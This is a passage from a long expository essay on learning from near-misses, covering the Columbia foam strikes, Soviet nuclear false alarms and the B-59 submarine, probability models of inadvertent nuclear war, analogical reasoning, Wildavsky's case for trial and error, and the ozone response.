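When the researchers applied the method to real records of American liver transplants, it also seemed to show that hospitals learned from deaths, but the apparent effect was only about half as large as in random data. They then looked for direct evidence of learning in what happened immediately after a death, and found none. When a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die within a day, by about 0.7 percentage points on a base of just over 1 percent.

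The criticism makes the 89 percent figure hard to rely on, but it does not prove that Madsen and Desai were wrong, since their controls may have reduced the problem and the critics did not reanalyse the launch data. It also weakens the contrast, found in much of this work, between how organisations learn from failures and how they learn from near-misses. If organisations learn less from failures than these studies suggest, their poor record with near-misses may partly reflect a general difficulty with learning.

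### Foam strikes on the Space Shuttle

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off the Space Shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. On 1 February the shuttle broke apart as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven crew members. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), foam debris had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches, and the crew had returned safely each time.

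The year before Columbia was lost, the shuttle Atlantis shed a piece of foam during launch, and NASA investigated only minimally. After the loss of Columbia, investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. strategy+business attributes the difference to the outcome, since one mission was a success and the other a catastrophe. The foam loss on Atlantis was a warning about the same fault while there was still time to correct it.

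The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described this pattern in her study of the earlier loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and called it the normalisation of deviance. People accept a small departure from what the design allows, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the departure as normal. The next one then has to be worse before anyone objects. This can happen without anyone being reckless or knowingly breaking a rule. At each step, people compare the latest event with recent experience when they should compare it with the original requirement.

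Seven harmless strikes were some evidence that foam was not always fatal, but much weaker evidence than they must have seemed. If nothing else had been known about the danger, Laplace's rule would put the chance of losing the shuttle on the next strike at 1 in 9. By the 95 percent standard used earlier for clean records, seven successes are consistent with a chance of loss as high as 35 percent. Both calculations treat every strike as alike, which makes the record look more reassuring than it was, because a strike on a robust part of the shuttle does not test a weak one. Engineers might have used their other knowledge of foam and heat shields to argue for a lower figure, but they could not have justified one from the seven safe landings alone.

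Organisational priorities matter as well as psychology. The official board that investigated the Columbia accident wrote, "NASA had conflicting goals of cost, schedule, and safety. Safety lost out." Dillon, Madsen and a NASA colleague later studied anomalies on the agency's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognised more near-misses when its leaders stressed safety over other goals and emphasised the importance of the project. Columbia flew in a period when NASA reported few near-misses. This is a correlation, and leaders who stress safety may also pay for more inspections, but it suggests that managers can influence which events staff treat as warnings.

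The Columbia case also looks clearer in hindsight. Tinsley writes that near-misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters. That is probably true, but anyone who looks back from a disaster will find the warnings that came before it and miss similar warnings that led to nothing. NASA had to deal with many anomalies besides foam and could not fully investigate each one. But it could have asked how bad each anomaly would have been with less luck, and foam strikes on a crewed vehicle's heat shield should then have ranked near the top.

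### When confidence is reasonable

Greater confidence after a near-miss is sometimes justified. If a levee holds against a four-metre flood, the people behind it have good reason to trust it in another flood of that height. They have learned less about whether it would hold at five metres, and they would have learned nothing about its strength if the river had stopped rising before reaching it. Similarly, a hurricane that turns out to sea gives homeowners no evidence that their houses would withstand one.

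Confidence after a near-miss is therefore reasonable to the extent that the event tested a safeguard and the next event will be similar. It is a mistake when chance prevented the disaster, or when near-misses come much more often than people had expected, as in the earlier worked example.

A near-miss should change nothing when people already know the odds. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) tested this case with real money in *Near-losses in insurance markets*. Participants faced a roulette wheel with 18 fields, one of which lost them 18 units of the experiment's currency. Stopping on a field next to the losing one counted as a near-loss. Before each of 18 spins, participants stated the price at which they would buy or sell insurance.

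When prices depended only on people's own valuations, near-losses made no significant difference. But when people traded in a market, buyers became more cautious after a near-loss and offered about 12 percent more for insurance. Heinrich and colleagues think buyers may have been guessing how others would react.

This is a useful limit on the earlier findings, but a fairly weak one. The condition in which people acted entirely alone had only 32 participants, and participants across the experiment saw an average of about two near-losses each. A roulette wheel also has no protective system like a levee or heat shield, so nobody could take a near-loss as evidence that the protection worked. That inference seems to drive much of the false confidence in the other experiments.

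It can be hard to tell whether safeguards or luck prevented an accident. One month of surveillance at four American airports recorded no collisions on the taxiways, but two aircraft sometimes came within three seconds of a possible collision. According to Georgetown University, this happened about once in 3,300 encounters between aircraft at Memphis and once in 18,600 at John F. Kennedy in New York. Memphis may have been more dangerous, or its controllers may have been more skilled at moving aircraft close together. To find out which, someone would have to look at individual encounters and check whether the controllers and pilots had them under control.

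### Remedies

An organisation cannot learn from near-misses it never hears about. When the management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives what share of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy, they usually said 2 to 5 percent. When she asked what share they treated as blameworthy, they said 70 to 90 percent. She concluded that many failures go unreported. A near-miss is even easier to keep quiet about, because there is no damage to explain.

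Confidential reporting, as in the NASA system for pilots, reduces the fear of blame. Gaskell's *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* describes health care research by Edmondson and colleagues which suggests that close calls can lead to improvements when staff feel comfortable speaking up. But confidentiality only helps with events that people already regard as near-misses. A pilot who thinks a landing went well will not report it, even if reporting is safe. Reports also need to reach someone with the power to act, as the unheeded warnings about the turbulence behind Boeing 757s showed.

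The airline researchers therefore recommend collecting reports of a wider range of events and looking for the cause of any departure from normal, even one that seems harmless. In 2000, the pilots of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 came in to land at Burbank, California, too steeply and too fast, and the aircraft ran off the runway, through a metal fence and across a street. Pilots had landed safely after similar approaches before. If the airline had treated each fast landing as a deviation, whatever the result, it could have acted before the crash. Collecting and investigating more reports costs money, however, and important reports can be missed among many trivial ones.

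Another remedy is to judge decisions without regard to how they turned out, but people find this difficult. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a classic experiment on outcome bias, the tendency to think better of a decision because it turned out well, and found the bias again. One of their estimates was 0.64 standard deviations, a moderate effect, with an uncertainty range of 0.21 to 1.08.

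Reviewers find it hard to ignore an outcome they know, so it would make sense for them to assess the decision before the outcome is known, or from a file that omits it. Engineers could also write down before a launch how much foam loss would be unacceptable, and keep to that figure even if the crew lands safely. The replication did not test any of these measures, but they have the advantage of not relying on people to resist the bias.

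A manager can also ask what would have happened with slightly worse luck. This leads people to see the near-miss as a disaster that almost happened rather than as proof that the system held, and experiments by Tinsley and colleagues give some reason to think that it makes them more careful. Dillon-Merrill (2020), who earlier published as Dillon, gives similar advice to officials who warn the public about hazards. She argues that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act, so those who were reassured by their last near-miss may also need to hear about the harm they could suffer.

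Asking what would have happened with worse luck is especially useful for terminal failures, because it needs no earlier accident to make the danger vivid. But it works by changing how people feel, and it can do that even when the danger was small. Almost any safe day can sound like a narrow escape if people imagine enough things going wrong. To use the question well, people have to say which event would have had to go differently and how likely that was, and they may disagree about both.

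## The dispute over nuclear close calls

Nuclear war is one of the dangers for which people have most often asked what would have happened with worse luck, and they still disagree sharply about the answer. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compiled 60 incidents that may have threatened to become nuclear war, including the Second World War, the only one that did. They did not judge how close each incident came, because experts disagree.

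Experts also disagree about whether such a war would be a terminal failure. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) write in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that a large nuclear war could lead to the collapse of civilisation and even human extinction. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) considers it a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Even if Scouras is right, a nuclear war would be too destructive to accept as a way of learning nuclear safety, so the close calls are some of the best evidence available.

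### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) note in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that this was a tense period and that the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. A computer reported that a satellite had detected an American missile launch, then four more.

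Petrov decided that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that he expected the United States to start a war with a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites. The ground radar, which should have picked up the missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Pavel Podvig, who studies Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, disputes the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). He has no doubt that Petrov made the right call under stress. But he argues that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, not to launch its missiles on a warning alone. In the 1980s it was moving towards launching while an attack was still under way, but under either plan it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory.

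Petrov was also far removed from any decision to retaliate. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and there were at least three command centres above his, the highest being the General Staff. According to Podvig, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, which would have put the forces in a position to retaliate.

Sources disagree even about what Petrov did. Podvig writes that Petrov called the next command centre and insisted that the alarm was false. But according to a press report reproduced by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, he decided not to notify his superiors. If the computer had already sent them the alarm, his silence would have left them without the only human judgement that it was false.

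Podvig's argument makes an immediate launch seem very unlikely, but it is less reassuring about what might have happened short of a launch. A preliminary command would have removed one of the barriers to launch before the next false signal, and the Americans might have noticed and reacted. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the alarm.

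### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet submarines left for Cuba. Each carried one nuclear torpedo according to the National Security Archive (2022), or three according to *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but according to Lewis and colleagues, nobody told the submarine captains.

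B-59 surfaced that night because its batteries were exhausted. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. Arkhipov later described blinding searchlights, more than 300 rounds of cannon fire and aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above them.

Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another of the submarines, gave the Archive the most detailed account of what followed. Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway and kept him from getting down quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

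Ketov was not on board. Three members of B-59's crew also confirmed that Savitsky gave the order, but none of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he spoke about it publicly only once, in 1997. He said nothing then about his own role and avoided the question of the nuclear torpedo. He did say that a captain in that position could have dived instinctively, and that nobody below would then have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at the submarine or around it.

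Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, gave a different version. According to Lewis and colleagues, he said that Savitsky lost his temper under the depth charges, before the submarine surfaced, and that Arkhipov and a political officer talked him out of attacking. Baum and colleagues also cite an account in which Arkhipov refused to permit a launch, and another in which the submarine was never close to launching.

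Savitsky's orders might not have stopped him from firing a nuclear torpedo. According to Lewis and colleagues, the captains could use their nuclear torpedoes if they came under fire on the surface, and Savitsky seems to have believed he was under fire. Three senior officers had to agree on B-59, while the other submarines needed only the captain and the political officer.

When the story became widely known in 2002, the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported. His claim assumes that firing a nuclear torpedo at warships, a catastrophe in itself, would have led to full-scale war. But the United States would still have had to decide how to respond, and nobody knows how likely it was to escalate that far.

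### Luck or control

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 cases of near nuclear use and concluded that the world has been lucky. They argue that deterrence and procedure do not fully explain why nobody used a nuclear weapon, because on several occasions the outcome depended on one person's judgement, often against protocol. Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author, has since argued that experts are too confident that leaders can control nuclear crises.

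The political scientist Scott Sagan had reached a similar view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) after studying American records. He argued that complicated systems fail in ways their designers do not foresee, and that precautions can themselves create danger. On the same day as the B-59 incident, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the Air Force sent two fighters to escort it home. Because of the alert, the fighters carried nuclear missiles instead of their usual ones. According to Sagan, the pilots' discipline was the only remaining control on those missiles.

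Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war and that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been prudent. Gavin (2020) similarly writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

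Simple arithmetic rules out the most extreme version of the view that luck prevented nuclear war. If each of the 13 cases in the Chatham House report had carried even odds of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 1 in 8,000. None of Tertrais's 49 cases led to nuclear war, which suggests an average chance of war below about 6 percent per case, by the 95 percent standard used earlier.

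But the average risk can be low even if one or two cases were very close calls. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the missile crisis at "between one in three and even", which Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, thinks may have been too pessimistic. If Kennedy was right and the other 48 cases were harmless, the chance of getting through all of them was still at least 50 percent. Tertrais's long list of well-handled incidents is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the worst one was.

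The two sides also classify the same facts differently. Arkhipov's intervention can look like luck, because he could have been on another submarine, or like control, because a navy puts senior officers on board partly to restrain captains. The blocked stairway is easier to classify as luck, since no one designed it as a safeguard.

### What would separate the two readings

One useful test is whether the same arrangement would probably have prevented a launch with different people on duty and slightly different timing. For 1983, Soviet records might show when the General Staff received the alarm and whether it recognised the mistake independently of Petrov. If it did, Petrov was one barrier among several, but if every level was waiting for his opinion, much more depended on who was working that night.

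The submarines B-36 and B-130 offer a rough comparison, because American forces also pursued them until they had to surface. Arkhipov was on neither, and each needed only two officers to agree to a launch, but neither fired. The captain of B-130 did order torpedoes readied, though according to Lewis and colleagues he mainly feared that his political officer would report him for reluctance. This suggests that restraint did not depend on Arkhipov alone, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two submarines, and their captains may never have believed, as Savitsky apparently did, that the war had started.

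Routine false alarms provide more data. In the American system, an alarm from one type of sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators check it. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the alarm, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. Only the third stage, a Missile Attack Conference, involves the president. Barrett and colleagues use yearly figures for 1977 to 1983 that total 999 conferences at the first stage and six at the second, and they treat the number that reached the third as effectively zero.

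The first barrier therefore stopped more than 99 percent of alarms. The second was tested only six times, and six successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39 percent. The last barrier, a president who has to decide whether to believe a false warning, was never tested. Tertrais's reading fits the early stages well, while the luck reading is hardest to refute at the last barrier.

Most of these alarms also came in calmer times than October 1962. In a crisis, alarms may become more frequent and people more willing to believe them, so several barriers could weaken at once. The political scientist Andrew Bennett recommends comparing the worst crises with milder ones. This would help show which conditions make leaders consider using nuclear weapons.

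### From incidents to probabilities

Barrett and colleagues used these figures to estimate the chance of inadvertent nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The core of their model is a chain like those in precursor analysis:

λ × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Here λ is the yearly number of false alarms, p₁ is the chance that an alarm passes from the first conference to the second, p₂ is the chance that it reaches the third, and p₃ is the chance that leaders then launch. The full model also includes alarms that operators cannot resolve in time during a crisis, and nuclear terrorist attacks that look like an attack by the other country.

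In Barrett and colleagues' model, a crisis has between a 0 and 6 percent chance of starting in any year, with 2 percent the most likely value, and lasts 13 to 30 days. They drew values for the uncertain inputs 10,000 times and calculated the yearly risk each time. They did this under two assumptions about when leaders might believe a false alarm.

| Yearly risk of inadvertent war | Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | Leaders would believe one only in a crisis |
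|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90 percent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

With these inputs, the two countries would spend less than 0.2 percent of the time in crisis, but crises account for about half of the mean risk in the first column.

The range is wide because nobody has data on the later steps. For a step that has never failed, the average estimate in the model follows Laplace's rule. The estimated chance that the next false alarm gets through is 1 in 32 if the step has stopped thirty, and 1 in 12 if it has stopped only ten.

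Barrett and colleagues point out that fewer false alarms also mean fewer tests of the barrier, which raises the model's estimate of the chance that the barrier will fail. With thirty alarms and a 1 in 32 chance of failure per alarm, the average number of failures at that step would be 0.94. With ten alarms and a 1 in 12 chance, it would be 0.83. Cutting the number of alarms by two-thirds would therefore reduce the estimate by only about 11 percent. A good part of the estimated risk reflects how little anyone knows about the later barriers.

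Barrett and colleagues make another equally important assumption, that Soviet and Russian procedures are roughly equivalent to American ones, including a readiness to launch before the first warhead lands. If Podvig is right about the Soviet Union, this assumption is wrong for the period that supplied the data. Their results suggest that removing one country's risk would roughly halve the total. The model also leaves out many ways the system could fail, so its estimate could be too high or too low.

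The historical record is a weak check on the results. If the chance of an inadvertent war were 7 percent a year, the chance of fifty years without one would be about 3 percent, so the top of the range looks too high. But the record is too short to show which of the lower values is right.

An earlier model by the engineer Martin Hellman, which Baum and colleagues describe, has the same weakness. It estimates the chance of a war that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman used history to estimate that a possible trigger occurs 0.06 times a year and leads to a crisis a third of the time. He had no historical record for the last two steps, from crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon and from there to full-scale war, so he guessed a probability of 10 to 50 percent for each. The model puts the chance of such a war between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year, and this 25-fold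 range comes entirely from those two guesses.

Baum and colleagues built a broader model that includes 14 ways a nuclear war could start. They declined to give a probability because an estimate would require considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong. Hellman (2020) still recommends detailed models for finding ways to reduce the risk, but now prefers a simpler method for a first estimate of its size.

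Comparing precautions seems the right use for these models, since they can do that even if their estimates of the total risk are unreliable. Barrett and colleagues estimate that if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. They estimate that it would fall to 0.5 percent if each country secretly took its forces off alert half the time.

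### What governments changed and what they kept secret

After the missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". It addressed the slow exchange of messages between the two leaders, but it would not have helped Savitsky. The warning about practice depth charges had reached Moscow but not the submarines, and B-59 had a damaged antenna and apparently could not contact the General Staff. Lewis and colleagues warn that the popular image of the hotline gives a false impression of how well rivals can communicate in a crisis.

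Coded locks deal more directly with the risk of an isolated officer, because a crew cannot arm the weapon without a code from higher command. Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the B-59 incident, so this safeguard came from foresight rather than from the close call. But a navy that expects to lose contact with its submarines in a war may not want weapons that their crews cannot fire without a message.

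Soviet missile forces of the time also relied heavily on their crews. According to Podvig (2025), specialised units installed the warhead on a missile in its silo and then handed the armed system over to the missile crew. The launch order would have come over the general-purpose military communication system.

Neither government could fully learn from B-59, because the people who knew about it kept quiet. The submarine commanders drafted a report for their superiors in Moscow in December 1962, but it does not mention any incident on B-59, according to the National Security Archive. The Americans did not know that the submarine they were hunting carried a nuclear weapon. A Russian journalist published the story in 1995, and it was not widely debated in public until 2002. For more than thirty years, people planning how to force a submarine to the surface could consider the incident only if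 they had heard about it privately.

Secrecy also kept each side from learning from the other's mistakes. In November 1979 an American technician loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a live warning computer. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union apparently had its own "training tape" accident in the same decade. Whichever country had its accident first might have prevented the other's by disclosing it, but would also have revealed a weakness in its own defences.

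The known cases are therefore a poor sample. None of the 13 in the Chatham House report involves China, France or North Korea, and the report warns against concluding that China and North Korea have had none. Baum and colleagues think they found a relatively large share of American incidents because the United States is more open. Bennett argues that even a fuller list would give only a lower bound on the danger. Sasan Aghlani, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, adds that governments want to avoid embarrassment as well as protect their launch policies.

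Incidents missing from the public record could mean that the danger was higher or lower than it appears. A hidden crisis would suggest that threats arise more often than people think, while thousands of hidden alarms that operators dismissed within minutes would suggest that the early barriers are strong. Governments have a reason to keep their current procedures vague, since an enemy finds it harder to plan when it is unsure when they would launch. They have less obvious reason to withhold how many alarms reached each stage forty years ago, and those counts would test the later barriers far better than further accounts of the Petrov incident.

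## Lessons from other cases and from smaller failures

Many dangers have had no known close calls. People who want evidence about an engineered virus, for example, have to look at natural epidemics, at accidents in other industries, or at experiments small enough to survive. This evidence helps only if what happened in those cases would also happen in the one that matters.

### How an analogy supports a conclusion

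The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the basic form of an argument from analogy. A well-known case, the source, is similar in some known ways to a less familiar one, the target, so a further feature of the source plausibly belongs to the target too. The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out such arguments in a table with a column for each case. The table can show known similarities, known differences, and features of the source that the target may or may not share.

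Suppose someone argues that humanity would survive an engineered virus because it survived the influenza of 1918.

| | Influenza of 1918 | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Spread through the air | Spreads through the air |
| Known likeness | No vaccine when it appeared | No vaccine when it appears |
| Known difference | Nobody chose its properties | Somebody chose its properties |
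| Open point | Most patients recovered | Unknown |

Hesse called the relations between the columns horizontal and the relations within a column, such as that between a cause and its effect, vertical. In this example the similarities are real, but they did not cause the outcome. Patients in 1918 recovered because of how the virus affected the body and how the body fought it, not because the virus spread through the air or because there was no vaccine. A designer might have changed the factors that led to recovery.

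The same table is much better evidence that the engineered virus could reach most countries before anyone had a vaccine, because both similarities help cause that outcome. An analogy can therefore be good evidence for one claim and nearly worthless for another.

John Stuart Mill thought that each resemblance between two cases makes it more probable that they are alike in some further way, unless people know the resemblance to be irrelevant. But even many resemblances may add little support. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the Sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. More likenesses of this kind would not have made his argument much stronger, because he didn't know which of Earth's features had allowed life to arise.

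Courts have to decide which similarities between cases matter, and their decisions can look odd at first. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Another court later applied the principle to a firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. But a court refused to apply it when a defective crane injured a workman. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the workman could examine the crane and knew about its defects, while the customer could not look inside the bottle.

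*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines two cases as analogous when the same system of relations holds in both, whether or not the things themselves are alike. Safety lessons can therefore come from distant fields. At the Salem nuclear plant, the same latch problem disabled both breakers. A shared fault could likewise disable any system with identical backups, including one without latches.

Even a good analogy usually shows only that an idea is worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a new compound, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape. He had seen this only with morphine, so he guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Researchers studying a terminal danger may be able to run the equivalent of the animal tests, but they cannot run the equivalent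 of the human tests.

### What banks learned from other banks

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether American commercial banks learned from trouble at other institutions. They judged the value of a lesson by whether it improved a bank's chances of survival. They compared failures with near-failures, trouble in a bank's own geographic market with trouble elsewhere, and trouble at other banks with trouble at thrifts, savings institutions that traditionally specialise in home loans.

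Banks benefited more from local trouble than from distant trouble, whether it happened at a bank or a thrift. Kim and Miner say this supports the idea that people learn best from experience they can easily find out about and apply. Near-failures at other banks helped more than failures did, but near-failures and failures at thrifts helped equally.

Reduced competition may explain part of the benefit to other banks, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. When a local bank fails, its customers need another bank, so its competitors may do better without having learned anything. But a bank that nearly fails stays open and keeps competing, and near-failures helped other banks more than failures did.

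Banks may learn more from another bank's near-failure than from a failure because they can also see what worked. A bank that recovers still has staff who know what went wrong and what they did about it, while others can learn only from the mistake of a bank that failed. This explanation is a guess, and it does not explain why the difference disappeared for thrifts.

If these results apply more widely, they are discouraging for anyone trying to learn about human extinction from other cases. Humanity has no close equivalent, and the nearest substitutes are extinct species, collapsed societies and failed organisations, which differ from it in scale and often in the cause of their failure. These examples can still be useful, but someone has to show for each one that the same cause could apply to humanity.

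The cases people can find are a biased sample. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* points out that the organisations open to study at any time have survived a process that eliminated many others. Studying only the survivors can lead people to false beliefs about good management.

Suppose 100 companies take a large gamble and 100 play safe. Half of the gamblers go bankrupt and lose everything, while the other half earn 20 percent. All the cautious companies earn 8 percent. An observer who sees only the surviving companies will conclude that gambling pays more than twice as well. But the gamblers lose 40 percent on average once the bankrupt companies are included.

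Someone who studies how civilisations recover from disaster could make the same mistake of learning only from survivors, because the societies that recovered usually left the best records. Researchers can avoid this by looking for the societies that failed, as air accident investigators do when they retrieve flight recorders from crashed planes.

### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

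People can also learn from their own small failures, and Wildavsky thought they had to. Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, Wildavsky (1979) used a letter to the editor of American Scientist, *Trial Without Error*, to attack the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes.

He argued that people cannot learn without error. The first version of a technology is rarely reliable, and later versions are safer because people have found its faults. A rule that prevents the first version therefore prevents the safer ones too. Doing nothing is also dangerous, because existing dangers continue and people lose the chance to reduce them. And since far more harms are possible than have ever happened, trying to guard against all of them would use up the resources that people need to deal with surprises.

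Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation, which means preventing harm, and resilience, which means overcoming difficulties after they arise. He wanted a balance between them, with much more resilience than he saw in public policy.

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed the argument into a general theory. Short's review essay, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), identifies a "rule of sacrifice" as central to the theory, meaning that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks. If one restaurant in a city poisons its customers and closes, the others can improve their kitchens. A city that protected every restaurant from failure would probably have worse food.

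This is a persuasive account of ordinary safety, but it presupposes errors that the whole survives, and human extinction is not one of them.

Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. According to Short, he preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, and recommended more resilience otherwise. This leaves a serious gap in the theory. If a danger is terminal and poorly understood, his advice is to rely on resilience, but nobody can recover from a terminal failure.

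Short raises a related objection, that damage to the biosphere may be approaching a point beyond which recovery is impossible. He also questions Wildavsky's inference that, because society had become safer while new hazards kept appearing, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short argues that many of these hazards were discovered, often through scientific monitoring, rather than introduced, and that governments deserve some of the credit for monitoring public health. The historical record also contains only errors that society survived, so it is much weaker evidence about how trial and error handles those it could not survive.

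The argument against trial without error is still strong. People can imagine how almost any new technology might lead to a global disaster, and a rule that banned every such technology would leave people exposed to dangers that the technologies could have reduced. The important question is which trials could plausibly be terminal. Wildavsky himself wrote that "if experience is unsafe, only theory is left."

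In his letter, he also favoured a variety of energy sources, so that the country could cope if one of them failed. He would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. Such diversity keeps the failure of one part from causing the whole system to fail, but only if the parts do not share a fatal flaw.

### Trials that stay contained

In the 1870s American farmers began to use inorganic pesticides, and beekeepers soon complained that their bees were dying. Morone and Woodhouse describe how entomologists tested the complaint by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying it as usual. A high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until their trees had finished blossoming before spraying, which spared many more bees than the test had killed.

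Biologists used containment more systematically in the 1970s, when they learned to splice genetic material from one organism into another. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape and cause an epidemic. At first, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, prohibited certain classes of experiment and required the rest to take place in secure laboratories (physical containment) and to use organisms that were unlikely to survive outside them (biological containment), such as K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium E. coli.

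Researchers then tested the danger within those limits. At a 1978 meeting in Ascot, England, 27 scientists, most of them virologists, concluded that putting the genes of a virus into K-12 was no riskier than working with the virus itself, and usually safer. The NIH reduced the biological containment requirements for K-12 that year and exempted most K-12 experiments from its rules in 1981. By the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any category of experiment.

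Morone and Woodhouse consider this their clearest example of a society averting catastrophe by a sensible process. Biologists could contain the worst case and test their estimates of the risk, so the early fears largely faded. Morone and Woodhouse contrast this with the dispute over nuclear power. Engineers had to prevent the worst case at a reactor because nobody could contain it, and estimates of its probability remained partly hypothetical, so each side could go on believing its own figures.

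Like the learners in the formal models with traps, the biologists needed some knowledge before their first experiment. If K-12 had been good at surviving outdoors, an accident during the tests might have caused the harm that the tests were meant to rule out. Morone and Woodhouse note that even after the K-12 results, some observers still worried about releasing engineered organisms into the environment and about moving from small laboratory experiments to industrial vats.

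Contained trials can also help with a problem of timing. Early in a technology's development, people do not know enough about its harms to control it effectively. By the time they do, businesses and institutions have adjusted to it and control is much harder. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the classic account of this problem to David Collingridge, a British historian of science.

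*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) proposes that government agencies temporarily ban a risky new technology and organise experiments to learn about its dangers in the meantime. The article applies the idea to fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles. The ban protects the public while the experiments run and gives regulators time to act before an industry becomes powerful enough to stop them. For a danger that nobody could survive, this would work only if the experiments were safe and other countries did not carry on with the technology.

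### Ozone loss as a smaller harm

Sometimes a trial is already under way across the whole world when people notice the danger. The response to ozone depletion shows how people can correct a global harm before it grows, even if Burton overstates how bad the damage could have become.

In late 1973 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that fluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, and a single chlorine atom could react with tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

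Scientists could not simply check whether the ozone was disappearing. Morone and Woodhouse report that ozone levels can vary by as much as 25 percent from day to day, and that most scientists doubted they could detect a loss caused by people until it reached about 5 percent. They tested the steps separately instead:

- Balloons collected air from as high as 17.4 miles. Fluorocarbons were reaching the stratosphere in the predicted amounts, and above about 9.3 miles they began to disappear at the predicted rate.
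- In laboratories, ultraviolet lamps split fluorocarbon molecules and released chlorine.
- Balloons and U-2 aircraft found more hydrochloric acid in the upper atmosphere than lower down, as scientists expected if chlorine from fluorocarbons was reacting there.

One industry spokesperson called for "a better test in nature" before the government demolished a major industry. But testing the complete theory in nature would have meant continuing to release fluorocarbons and waiting for measurable damage. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of fluorocarbons in aerosols without waiting for such damage.

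The larger correction came after 1985, when British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that the models of the time had not predicted. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. The separate tests had correctly identified the mechanism but had not shown how strongly it would act over the pole. Fortunately, the damage appeared while people still had time to respond.

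They had less time than the measured damage would suggest, because fluorocarbons can take ten years to reach the stratosphere. If production grows by 10 percent a year, the amount leaving the ground today is about 2.6 times the amount now arriving, which left ten years ago. People who stop production as soon as they see damage will therefore see it get worse before it gets better. People can correct a slow harm only if they can also survive the damage already on its way.

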